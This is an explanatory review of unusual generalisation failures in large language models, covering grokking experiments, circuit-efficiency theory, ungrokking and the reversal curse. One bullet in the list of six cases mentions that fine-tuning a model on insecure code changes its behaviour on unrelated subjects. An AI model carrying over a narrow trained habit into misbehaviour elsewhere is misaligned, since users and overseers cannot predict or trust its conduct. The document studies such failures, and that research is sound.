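# Unusual generalisation failures of large language models, how they are identified, and whether grokking explains them

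## What counts as an unusual generalisation failure

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It acquires its knowledge and skills from examples, and its usefulness depends on how far it can apply them beyond those examples. It can often apply them widely, but some of its failures are puzzling because the model plainly has what it needs to succeed. It may state a fact when asked one way but not when asked another, or pick up a bad habit from a small set of examples and then behave badly on subjects those examples never covered. These failures matter to anyone who tests a model on one kind of question and relies on it for another, and they are also evidence about what the model learned.

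### How a language model learns

The program cuts text into tokens, which are roughly word-sized pieces. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in a neural network. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next in some existing text slightly more probable. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. Each term is zero if the model gave the actual token a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

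Learning to predict text can teach a network more than which words occur together. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a text that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To predict the rest of the solution to a problem it has not seen before, a network needs the procedure for multiplication. If the same problem appeared many times in the training text, the network could predict the solution just as well by memorising the answer, so its training loss would not show which of the two it had learned.

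Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining, which is next-token prediction on a very large body of text, produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) explains that one part of post-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller collection of dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Another part, reinforcement learning, rewards outputs that the developers want and penalises others. The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and training steps are entirely public. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and coding, then on long documents, and then post-trained. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis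 via Task Complexity* (2026), their post-training took 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining. Fine-tuning means any further training on a smaller dataset, and researchers who study generalisation often fine-tune a finished model on a few thousand examples of their own, or far fewer.

A language model can draw on information in its weights, where training put it, or in its prompt, the text it receives when used. Researchers call information in the prompt in-context. How well a model generalises from a fact can depend on whether the fact is in the weights or the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a set of invented facts, either by fine-tuning it on them or by putting them all in the prompt. One of their datasets paired nonsense statements,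 such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon", to test whether the model would conclude that all troff are yomp. The model did somewhat better than chance after fine-tuning, and much better than that with the same statements in the prompt. But when it had to infer everything about a category from one fact, its parent category, the prompt brought hardly any gain over fine-tuning.

Putting information in the prompt rather than the weights can change how a model generalises, not just how well. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) reports an earlier experiment with small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The networks followed a general rule when the information was in the weights, but relied on similarity to the given examples when it was in the prompt.

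### Within the training distribution and beyond it

Generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data. For decades, researchers measured it by splitting a dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*). The test items are new samples of the same kind of data, so success on them is generalisation within the training distribution. Models improved very quickly by this measure, with scores on GLUE, a popular set of language tests, rising from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. Over the same period, many studies found models with excellent scores that failed when the test text came from a different genre, combined familiar parts in a new way or lacked a superficial clue the model had relied on. Inputs that differ systematically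 from the training data are called out-of-distribution, and the unusual failures mostly occur on these inputs.

It can be hard to tell what is new to a large language model, because the pretraining text runs to trillions of tokens and most developers do not publish it. Many experiments therefore use invented people, animals and words. Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the model scored near chance on their questions before they gave it their facts.

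Generalisation can fail in two ways, and one round of fine-tuning can produce both. In under-generalisation, the model does not extend something it has learned to a case where it applies. For example, a hotel might fine-tune a model on its menus and staff manual. The model correctly lists almonds among the ingredients of the lemon tart, but answers yes when asked whether a guest with a nut allergy may order it. In over-generalisation, the model extends something it has learned to cases where nobody meant it to apply. If the hotel's manual forbids staff to name other guests, the model might refuse to answer a history quiz question about who attended the Congress of Vienna.

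### Why a wrong answer is not enough

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails to name Oasis as the famous band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The wrong answer looks the same whatever its cause. The model may never have stored the fact, or the fact may be in its weights but unreachable from the name of the club. The model may also usually answer correctly but have missed this time by chance, since programs commonly pick each token by weighted random choice. If a question requires reasoning, the task may also be beyond the model's ability.

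Reading the wrong answers closely helps less than one would hope. For *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), a test of how completely models know a subject and how well they combine what they know, researchers sorted 100 wrong answers from Google's Gemini-3-Flash by hand. In 42, the model lacked, left out or misstated needed facts. In 17 it did not recognise what knowledge the question called for, in 38 it identified the relevant knowledge but misapplied it, and 3 were formatting errors. Of the 5,808 wrong answers in *KLEAR* (2026), which concerns Korean-language tests, 3,422 were failures of knowledge, 1,736 were failures to apply available knowledge, and 650 were other errors such as invalid outputs. In 1,401 of the application failures, the model had stated the correct rule but misjudged its scope, conditions or exceptions.

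So in both samples, about a third of the errors occurred when the relevant knowledge was plainly present, which is a good reason to take such failures seriously. The rest remain ambiguous because both schemes group facts the model lacks with facts it has but failed to produce.

### A working test for "unusual"

A generalisation failure is unusual if it meets three conditions:

1. The knowledge or skill that the task needs is demonstrably present in the model.
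2. The model succeeds on a close variant of the task.
3. The model's other abilities gave no reason to expect the failure.

The demand for demonstrated knowledge excludes plain ignorance. Calderon and colleagues show how an experimenter can meet it without looking inside the model. They distinguish encoding, which is having a fact stored in the weights, from recall, which is being able to produce it when asked. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and put each question to a model eight times. A question's grade is g = c / (c + i), where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. To test encoding, they gave the model the source text up to the point where the answer comes, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about it; the fact counts as encoded if g exceeds 0.5 on at least one of these two tasks. It counts as known only if g exceeds 0.5 on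 all of four ordinary questions, which differ in phrasing and in which end of the fact they ask for. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, and yet they could not recall 25–33% without first producing intermediate reasoning. (A chain of thought is such reasoning written out before the answer.)

Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since one success in two is an easier standard than four in four. The facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are especially likely to train on, so the 95–98% figure can't be assumed to hold for facts in general. But the result establishes that a wrong answer from a frontier model is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored the fact.

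Repeating a question deals with random error. A single wrong answer means little, because models still produce inconsistent outputs when given identical inputs, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked each question six times and kept only those that a model got right every time or never got right. They then repeated the questions it had always got right with different text around them, and between 4% and 24% of the answers were wrong. Prompts that contained false answers to other questions produced the highest error rates, but a plain request for factual and precise answers also caused some errors. Under that request, Llama-3.1-8B, which had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, switched to the Arctic fox. These were small models from 2024,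 so the percentages are out of date, but the procedure is still sound.

Requiring success on a close variant excludes tasks that are simply too hard for the model. A model that gets every twenty-digit multiplication wrong, for example, has reached the limit of its arithmetic ability, which is not unusual. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) similarly distinguishes plainly poor performance from performance that looks adequate but breaks under minor variations. Closeness is hard to judge, because people tend to call two tasks close if they would find them equally easy, while language models are often strong on one task and weak on another that looks similar. A better variant requires the same facts and steps and changes only one other thing. Lampinen and colleagues' comparison does this by keeping the facts and questions fixed and changing only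 whether the facts are in the model's weights or in the prompt.

The condition about expectation is the awkward one, because surprise depends on the observer, and someone who has read about a failure will expect it next time. The condition therefore concerns what a person could have forecast from the model's other abilities, without having seen this failure or one like it. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. For each of 24 propensities, meaning stable tendencies to behave in a certain way, they trained three models to show more of it and measured how far other propensities shifted as a side effect, which they call spillover. Claude Opus 5.5, given a description of the experiment, made forecasts whose rank correlation with the measured shifts was about 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement and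 0 none. Predictions based on the results of the same fine-tuning on the other models reached 0.71. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because the study used one training run for each combination and one automated judge. Still, they suggest that such side effects are hard to foresee by reasoning even though they are fairly consistent across models, so an unusual failure need not be peculiar to one model.

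The conditions apply slightly differently to over-generalisation. The model must be capable of the right behaviour, which we can tell if it behaved properly before the extra training, or still does when the prompt lacks the trigger for the wrong behaviour. The hotel's model would qualify if it had readily named the delegates at Vienna before it was trained on the staff manual.

### Six cases and a possible explanation

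Six documented failures are candidates under this test:

- A model that has learned a fact in one direction often cannot produce it in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse.
- A model can answer two questions separately and fail the single question that needs both answers in turn.
- A model does arithmetic correctly on some numbers and incorrectly on others that call for the same procedure.
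- A model solves a familiar problem and goes wrong when someone changes a detail that matters.
- The form of a prompt, such as its formatting or phrasing, sets off behaviour that does not suit its content.
- Fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, changes a model's behaviour on subjects that have nothing to do with the task.

Failures involving reversed facts, two-part questions and arithmetic are under-generalisation, while those involving the form of the prompt and narrow training are over-generalisation. Failure on the altered problem can be either or both, because the model may fail to extend its reasoning to the new version or may extend a remembered answer too far.

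In small experiments, researchers have seen neural networks memorise their training examples first and begin to generalise only much later, an effect called grokking. The question is whether the mechanisms behind grokking could also explain these six failures in language models, which are vastly larger and learn from far more varied text.

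## What small grokking experiments found

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported grokking in *Grokking*. They trained networks with about 400,000 weights, far fewer than a language model has, on tasks so small that they could list every possible question. The small scale later let other researchers examine what had changed inside such networks.

### Tables with half the entries missing

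Most of the tasks were modular arithmetic, in which counting starts again after a fixed number, as it does on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, and arithmetic modulo 97 works the same way with 97 positions. Power and colleagues wrote out the full table for an operation such as division modulo 97, trained a small transformer on a random share of the entries, and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 lies between 4 and 6. It could learn about a symbol only from the equations that contained it.

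The division table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and the best-known run used half of them for training. The network got almost all of these right in fewer than 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the grokking delay as the time to reach good test accuracy divided by the time to reach good training accuracy, which was about 1,000 in this run. Anyone who had stopped training when training accuracy levelled off would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

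The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. With a large share of the table, training and test accuracy rose almost together, but with less data the delay grew steeply. For one operation, which combines reorderings of five objects, the network needed roughly 25–30% of the table, and in that range removing 1% of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. On some tasks, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it failed even with 95% of the table.

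Power and colleagues also compared training methods. Weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the network's parameters small, helped most. It more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, compared with most of the alternatives. But they ran the famous division experiment without weight decay, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin, so any theory of grokking that relies on weight decay must also explain that result.

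The missing entries came at random from the same table as the training entries, so the test stayed within the training distribution. This is one reason to be cautious about applying the results to failures that mostly occur outside that distribution.

### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the algorithm that one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

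The finished network adds numbers by adding angles:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The number a becomes the angle wa, which the network represents by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle.
2. It adds the angles of a and b by multiplying and combining their coordinates: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The sum wraps around at 113 automatically, because a full turn brings a point back to where it started.
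3. It scores every possible answer c by computing cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.
4. It does all this for several values of k, called frequencies, and adds up the scores. This network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A single frequency would barely separate right answers from wrong ones. Take 100 + 50, which is 37 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At frequency 35, however, 45 scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores about 1.4. (Pretrained language models also represent numbers partly through such waves.)

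Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's computation to test whether it used the waves they had found. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's loss. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise.

The same kind of removal, applied to copies of the network saved during training, shows how the algorithm developed. Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change smoothly before accuracy does. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it stays low as long as the network can answer from memory. The two measures divide training into three phases:

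- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fall together, because the network fits the training pairs without the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. Restricted loss begins to fall and excluded loss rises, as the network comes to rely on the addition circuit even for pairs it had memorised. Ordinary training and test loss hardly move.
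- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The weights shrink sharply, the memorised answers disappear and test loss suddenly drops.

So the sudden jump in accuracy came at the end of a long, gradual change. The addition circuit existed well before the jump, but the memorised component was still contributing to the network's answers on new pairs.

These measures work only in hindsight. Researchers usually derive a progress measure from the mechanism in the trained network, then apply it to copies saved earlier in training, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come, and their measures apply only to small networks trained on this one task.

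### Circuit efficiency

The shrinking weights suggest that weight decay drives the change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed this idea into a theory with testable predictions. A network gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Once all its training answers are correct, it can still reduce its loss by making the logits larger, which makes it more confident. Larger logits normally require larger weights, and weight decay penalises those. The quantity that training minimises is

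loss = average of −log p(correct answer) + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. Circuit efficiency is how strongly a circuit can favour the right answer for a given size of its parameters. If two circuits both answer the training examples correctly, training can lower the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

On this theory, grokking occurs under three conditions:

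1. The network can fit the training data with a memorising circuit, which fails on new inputs, or with a generalising circuit, which succeeds on them.
2. The generalising circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly.

Varma and colleagues used a simulation to check that these conditions suffice for grokking, replacing the circuits with two adjustable lookup tables. When all three conditions held, test loss fell late. When they made the generalising table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables were learned equally quickly, it fell without a delay.

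Efficiency depends on the number of training examples. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for almost every new example, whereas a generalising circuit already gets new examples right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that to reach a certain confidence a memorising circuit needs 0.5 units of squared weight per example, and a generalising circuit needs 600 units however many examples there are.

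| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of generalising | Cheaper circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 600 | memorising |
| 1,200 | 600 | 600 | neither |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 600 | generalising |

The memorising circuit's value, 0.5 × D, equals the generalising circuit's value, 600, at D = 1,200 training examples. This is the critical dataset size, above which the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising one. Each circuit's penalty is its value times α/2, so doubling α doubles both penalties and leaves the critical dataset size at 1,200. If α is zero, both penalties are zero and the theory gives no reason for either circuit to dominate.

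Real networks behaved as the example assumes. To isolate memorisation, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random answers, which have no rule to discover. These networks needed larger weights to produce a given logit as the number of examples grew. Networks that had learned the addition rule needed weights of the same size regardless of the amount of data. The results varied considerably with the random starting weights, so the critical dataset size differs somewhat from run to run.

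The theory also led to a prediction that nobody had tested. Suppose a network has generalised from 3,000 examples and then continues training on only 400 of them. It still answers all 400 correctly, but its generalising circuit needs 600 units of parameter norm, while memorising the 400 would need only 200. Further training should therefore bring memorisation back and ruin performance on everything else. Varma and colleagues observed this effect, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole addition table modulo 113 and then continued with subsets of different sizes. Below a certain subset size, final test accuracy dropped abruptly from near perfect to near zero. The drop came at the same size for every strength of weight decay they tried, and the pattern recurred on many other tasks. The networks lost a general rule without seeing anything new, whereas ordinary forgetting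 typically happens when new material displaces what a network knew.

Close to the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues looked for this outcome, which they call semi-grokking, in 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training examples. In at least six runs, the network clearly ended with middling test accuracy, which it reached long after it had learned the training examples. One of these runs stopped at 83%. This is weaker support for the theory than ungrokking, because the theory allowed semi-grokking but did not require it.

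### Other explanations for the delay

An earlier explanation attributes grokking to weights that are too large at the start of training. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, fixed the overall size of a network's weights at various values and measured the lowest training loss it could reach at each. Above a certain size, the network could always fit the training data, but it did well on test data only within a middle range. A network that starts above that range quickly finds a solution that fits the training data but fails elsewhere. Weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until they reach the range where the network generalises. Shrinking them from size w₀ to size w_c with weight decay of strength γ takes a time of ln(w₀/w_c)/γ, so halving the weight decay should double the wait. Measurements on modular addition fitted this relation well.

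Liu and colleagues tested the explanation by inducing grokking in some tasks and suppressing it in another. Networks trained to recognise handwritten digits normally generalise without delay. The researchers created a delay by enlarging the initial weights and cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000, and they produced weaker grokking with film reviews and data on molecules. For modular addition, they almost eliminated the delay by holding the weights at a fixed, small size throughout training.

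Weight size can't be the whole explanation, though. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay. It grokked while its weights grew. They attribute the delay to how the network learns. In lazy training, the network fits the data by recombining the features it started with, and these come from random initial weights. Its output then stays close to

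f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where x is the input, w₀ the initial weights and w the current ones. The gradient ∇f(w₀, x), which records how the output responds to small changes in the weights, stays fixed. In rich training the network changes its features too, which lets it find solutions that no recombination of the original ones would give. A long delay arises when the initial features suit the task badly, the network starts out lazy, and the dataset is large enough for eventual generalisation but too small for immediate generalisation.

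Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant to separate the effect of laziness from that of weight size. A large constant makes training lazier without changing the initial weights. Changing only this constant made grokking disappear or become more extreme, both in digit recognition and in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Large initial weights therefore seem to matter because they make training lazy. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) supports this explanation mathematically, describing a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution, then a slow drift towards the rich one. On this view, weight decay triggers or speeds up the move from lazy to rich.

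Many networks never generalise without weight decay. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this to rounding errors. Networks usually convert logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives answer y the probability e^(z_y) / Σ e^(z_c), where z_y is its logit and the sum runs over all possible answers c. If there are two possible answers, and the correct one has a logit of 2 and the other 0, the loss is 0.127. Doubling both logits lowers the loss to 0.018 without changing which answer the network picks. After training accuracy reaches 100%, most of each weight update scales the logits in this way, and useful learning slows down.

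The scaling can eventually halt learning. At a logit gap of 20, the wrong answer's term in the softmax sum is only about two billionths the size of the correct answer's. Computers commonly store numbers to about seven significant digits, so adding the smaller term doesn't change the sum. The calculated loss is then exactly zero, and much of the training signal disappears. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. With higher numerical precision, networks improved for longer before they stalled. When the researchers replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without regularisation, even as their weights grew.

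The long delay before generalisation is not inherent in modular addition, since two separate changes removed it. The first was to delete the part of each update that only scales the existing weights, after which one network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. The second was to write each number as a random string of 14 binary digits, which is harder to memorise than a separate symbol for each number. Training and test accuracy then rose together.

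*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking outside neural networks, in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts new points from their similarity to known ones. The models minimised the sum of an error term and a complexity term, and the late improvement did not occur without the complexity term. The paper suggests that grokking may be possible wherever error and complexity together guide the search for a solution. The regression example was contrived, with two training points, three irrelevant inputs and initial weights that relied heavily on the irrelevant ones. In a broader experiment with neural networks on six arithmetic tasks, adding random, irrelevant inputs lengthened the delay roughly exponentially with the number added.

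### How far the efficiency theory reaches

In all these explanations, the model can fit its training data in more than one way, it first finds a way that fails on new inputs, and training keeps changing it after it gets the training answers right. They differ on why the better solution takes longer and what eventually produces it. Weight decay has a role in most of them, since it shrinks large weights, helps a network out of lazy training and counteracts the scaling that leads to softmax collapse.

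Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, has a similar but weaker preference for efficient circuits. That might explain the division experiment, but it fits less easily with cases where the weights grow throughout. A larger gap is that the theory assumes the generalising circuit is learned slowly, without explaining why. It therefore cannot explain why rescaling the output or rewriting the numbers removes the delay, or why building the symmetries of modular addition into the network shortened or eliminated it in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026). *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) still described the reason grokking takes so long as an open question.

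Ungrokking, in which a network returns to memorisation after further training on a smaller dataset, is the strongest evidence for the efficiency theory. The network already answers every example in that dataset correctly, so it has almost no error left to correct and something else must push it back. Weight decay's penalty on large weights is a natural candidate. The efficiency theory is therefore most convincing as an explanation of which solution the network ends up with under weight decay, while rival theories better explain the delay before generalisation.

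A language model would probably generalise less abruptly than these small networks. A sharp jump requires two distinct groups of circuits with none in between, but Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds.

### Five signs to look for

If a generalisation failure in a language model has the same cause as the failures in these experiments, it should show five signs:

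1. **Delayed improvement with more training.** The model begins to succeed on new cases long after it has fitted the relevant training examples, without receiving any new ones.
2. **A data threshold.** Below a certain number of relevant examples, longer training does not help. Above it, the model eventually generalises, and sooner with more data.
3. **Dependence on regularisation.** Stronger weight decay shortens the wait, within limits, but leaves the data threshold where it was. Its absence would not rule out grokking, since Kumar and colleagues and Prieto and colleagues produced the effect without weight decay.
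4. **Reversibility.** A model that has overcome the failure relapses if training continues on too few of the same examples. Forgetting after training on different material would not count, because it has other common causes.
5. **Two identifiable competing circuits.** Researchers can locate a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit inside the model. Removing the memorising circuit improves its answers to new cases, and removing the generalising circuit ruins them. This is the hardest sign to establish and the most informative, because slow improvement and data thresholds can arise in many other ways.

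## Facts known in one direction only: the reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named the failure of language models to reverse facts they have learned. In its best-known example, GPT-4 correctly identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

### Invented celebrities

To control what a model had seen, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrity names and descriptions, then paired them at random. One invented person, Daphne Barrington, was the director of a virtual reality film. The training data covered three groups of 30 people. The name always came before the description for the first group and after it for the second. The third group's facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such statements are reversible. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases. The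 researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on this data, then asked it about the first two groups in both directions, using new phrasings.

The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did well only in the direction it had seen. For people whose description had come first, it gave the right name 96.7% of the time, but the right description only 0.1% of the time. For people whose name had come first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time and the right name never. (The 50.0% is lower partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

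A model might have learned something about the reverse direction without ranking the right answer first. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name from the dataset. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, so the correct name was slightly less likely. None of the 12 runs, which covered four sizes of GPT-3, showed a statistically significant difference. Changing the training settings, using a Llama model and training on a dataset of 40,000 documents did not help either.

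The same models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt. After three worked examples, every size of GPT-3 scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one. The reversal curse counts as an unusual failure because the models can reverse such facts, and their answers in the trained direction show that the fact is in their weights.

The reversal curse affects instructions as well as names. In another experiment, Llama models learned instructions for answering particular questions. When the instructions gave the question before the answer, the models later answered more than 80% of the questions as instructed. When the answer came first, they did so for less than 7%, probably by chance.

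### Evidence from pretraining

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, and a result from fine-tuning on short invented documents might not apply to facts learned that way. Berglund and colleagues looked for the same pattern in facts about 1,000 real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked to name the parent's child, it named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs.

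This test is less conclusive than the first one. It includes only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the other direction, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which the names appeared in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private people. But Llama-1 base models, which had no such post-training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

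More direct evidence comes from influence functions, which estimate how much an extra training document would change the probability of a given output. According to Berglund and colleagues, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied this method in 2023 to pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a model produced B after A, documents with A before B had far more influence than documents with B before A, which seemed to help only by making the words of B more likely in general. Similarly, documents with Mandarin before English had little influence on translation from English into Mandarin. The method relies on several approximations and the models were private, but the evidence concerns ordinary pretraining, unlike the experiment with invented celebrities.

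Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the curse independently in the same month, in part 3.2 of their series *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each of which began with the person's full name. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, training a model on the biographies, plus questions and answers about half of the people, and testing it on the other half. Given every detail in a biography, the model produced the right full name 0.0% of the time. The curse therefore also affects models trained from scratch.

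### What Bayes' rule implies

A model that predicts the description from the name has, in a sense, all the information it needs to predict the name from the description. Bayes' rule gives the connection:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / Σ P(B | A′) × P(A′),

where A is the right name, B the description, and the sum runs over all candidate names A′. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely names. The model gives the description a probability of 0.5 after the right name and one in a million after each of the others. The probability of the right name given the description is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 999 × 0.000001), or about 0.998.

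Given the description, a language model normally computes the probabilities of the next token directly, without applying Bayes' rule. To apply the rule, it would have to try every candidate name, work out how likely the description is after each, and compare the results. The training loss does not encourage this. A document that states "A is B" adds −log P(A) − log P(B | A) to the loss, and the network can make both terms small whatever it outputs when it starts from B. The probability of the pair also equals P(B) × P(A | B), but left-to-right training never uses that factorisation.

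Bayes' rule also does not determine which sentences can be reversed. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* that someone who reads "John is tall" should not expect to read "tall is John". A model has to learn which relations are reversible. Ordinary text contains many examples, since writers often vary the order of a name and a description. Berglund and colleagues argue that a good learner would learn this pattern and apply it to each new fact.

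### Weights that change in one direction

Berglund and colleagues suggest one explanation for the reversal curse. Training on "A is B" may change the network's representation of A so that it contains information about B, but that update need not add information about A to the representation of B.

Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this for two simplified networks. The simpler one reads a single token x and gives each possible next token y the logit

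l(y | x) = xᵀΘy,

where x and y stand for the tokens' vectors and Θ is a matrix of weights. If each vector has a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, the logit of token j after token i is just the matrix entry Θᵢⱼ. Training on "i, then j" raises Θᵢⱼ. The reverse answer depends on Θⱼᵢ, a different number, which the update does not raise. Under certain assumptions, the same holds for a one-layer transformer. The probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer never exceeds 1/M, where M is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. (A similar proof covers a network that learns separately that A leads to B and B to C, and cannot go directly from A to C.)

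These proofs in effect give every ordered pair of tokens its own adjustable parameter, so a fact and its reverse share no parameters. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, show that the outcome can change when the weights are linked. They studied a one-layer transformer in which two trained matrices multiply to form a matrix W. Gradient descent then favours a W that fits the data with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of W's singular values, which measure how strongly W stretches vectors in different directions.

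Their network still shows the curse when trained on forward facts alone. They then added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an identity bridge. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but after they are added, the correct reverse answer gets the highest logit.

A simplified example with one couple shows why. Let the columns of a 2 × 2 matrix stand for the input and the rows for the output, both in the order Alice, Bob. The fact that Alice's husband is Bob puts a 1 in the bottom left. The reverse fact, that Bob's wife is Alice, would go in the top right, where x marks the unknown entry.

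- **Forward fact only.** The rows are (0, x) and (1, 0), and the nuclear norm is 1 + |x|. It is smallest at x = 0, so the reverse fact stays out.
- **Forward fact and identity bridge.** The rows are (1, x) and (1, 1). The nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24, at x = 0, and falls to its minimum of 2 at x = 1. The matrix with the reverse fact is now the cheaper one.

The proof assumes that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites, which builds in part of the symmetry. But Ma and colleagues also tried the idea on a pretrained model with a billion parameters. The model reached 50% on reversal tasks, compared with almost zero after training on forward facts alone. One-way updates therefore explain the usual result, but left-to-right training does not make it inevitable. The preference for a small norm also resembles the efficiency theory of grokking, although here it comes from gradient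 descent rather than weight decay.

### Which words the model has to predict

Another explanation attributes the curse to the left-to-right training objective. Ouail Kitouni and colleagues called the problem the "factorization curse", because training uses only one of the possible ways to split a text's probability into factors. Models that learn to fill in blanks use more of these ways. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model of this kind. GLM gave the right description for about 80% of the names in a reversal test, and Llama for none. The two models differ in other ways, but a fine-tuning method designed to avoid the curse raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

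Golovneva and colleagues kept the left-to-right objective and changed the training text. In reverse training, the model sees every document twice, once in normal order and once reversed. When they reversed the order of all the words, names were reversed too, as in "Pfeiffer Lee Mary". In the biography test, a model trained this way gave 99.3% of last names correctly but 0.0% of full names. A model trained on reversed text with names kept intact gave 99.0% of full names correctly.

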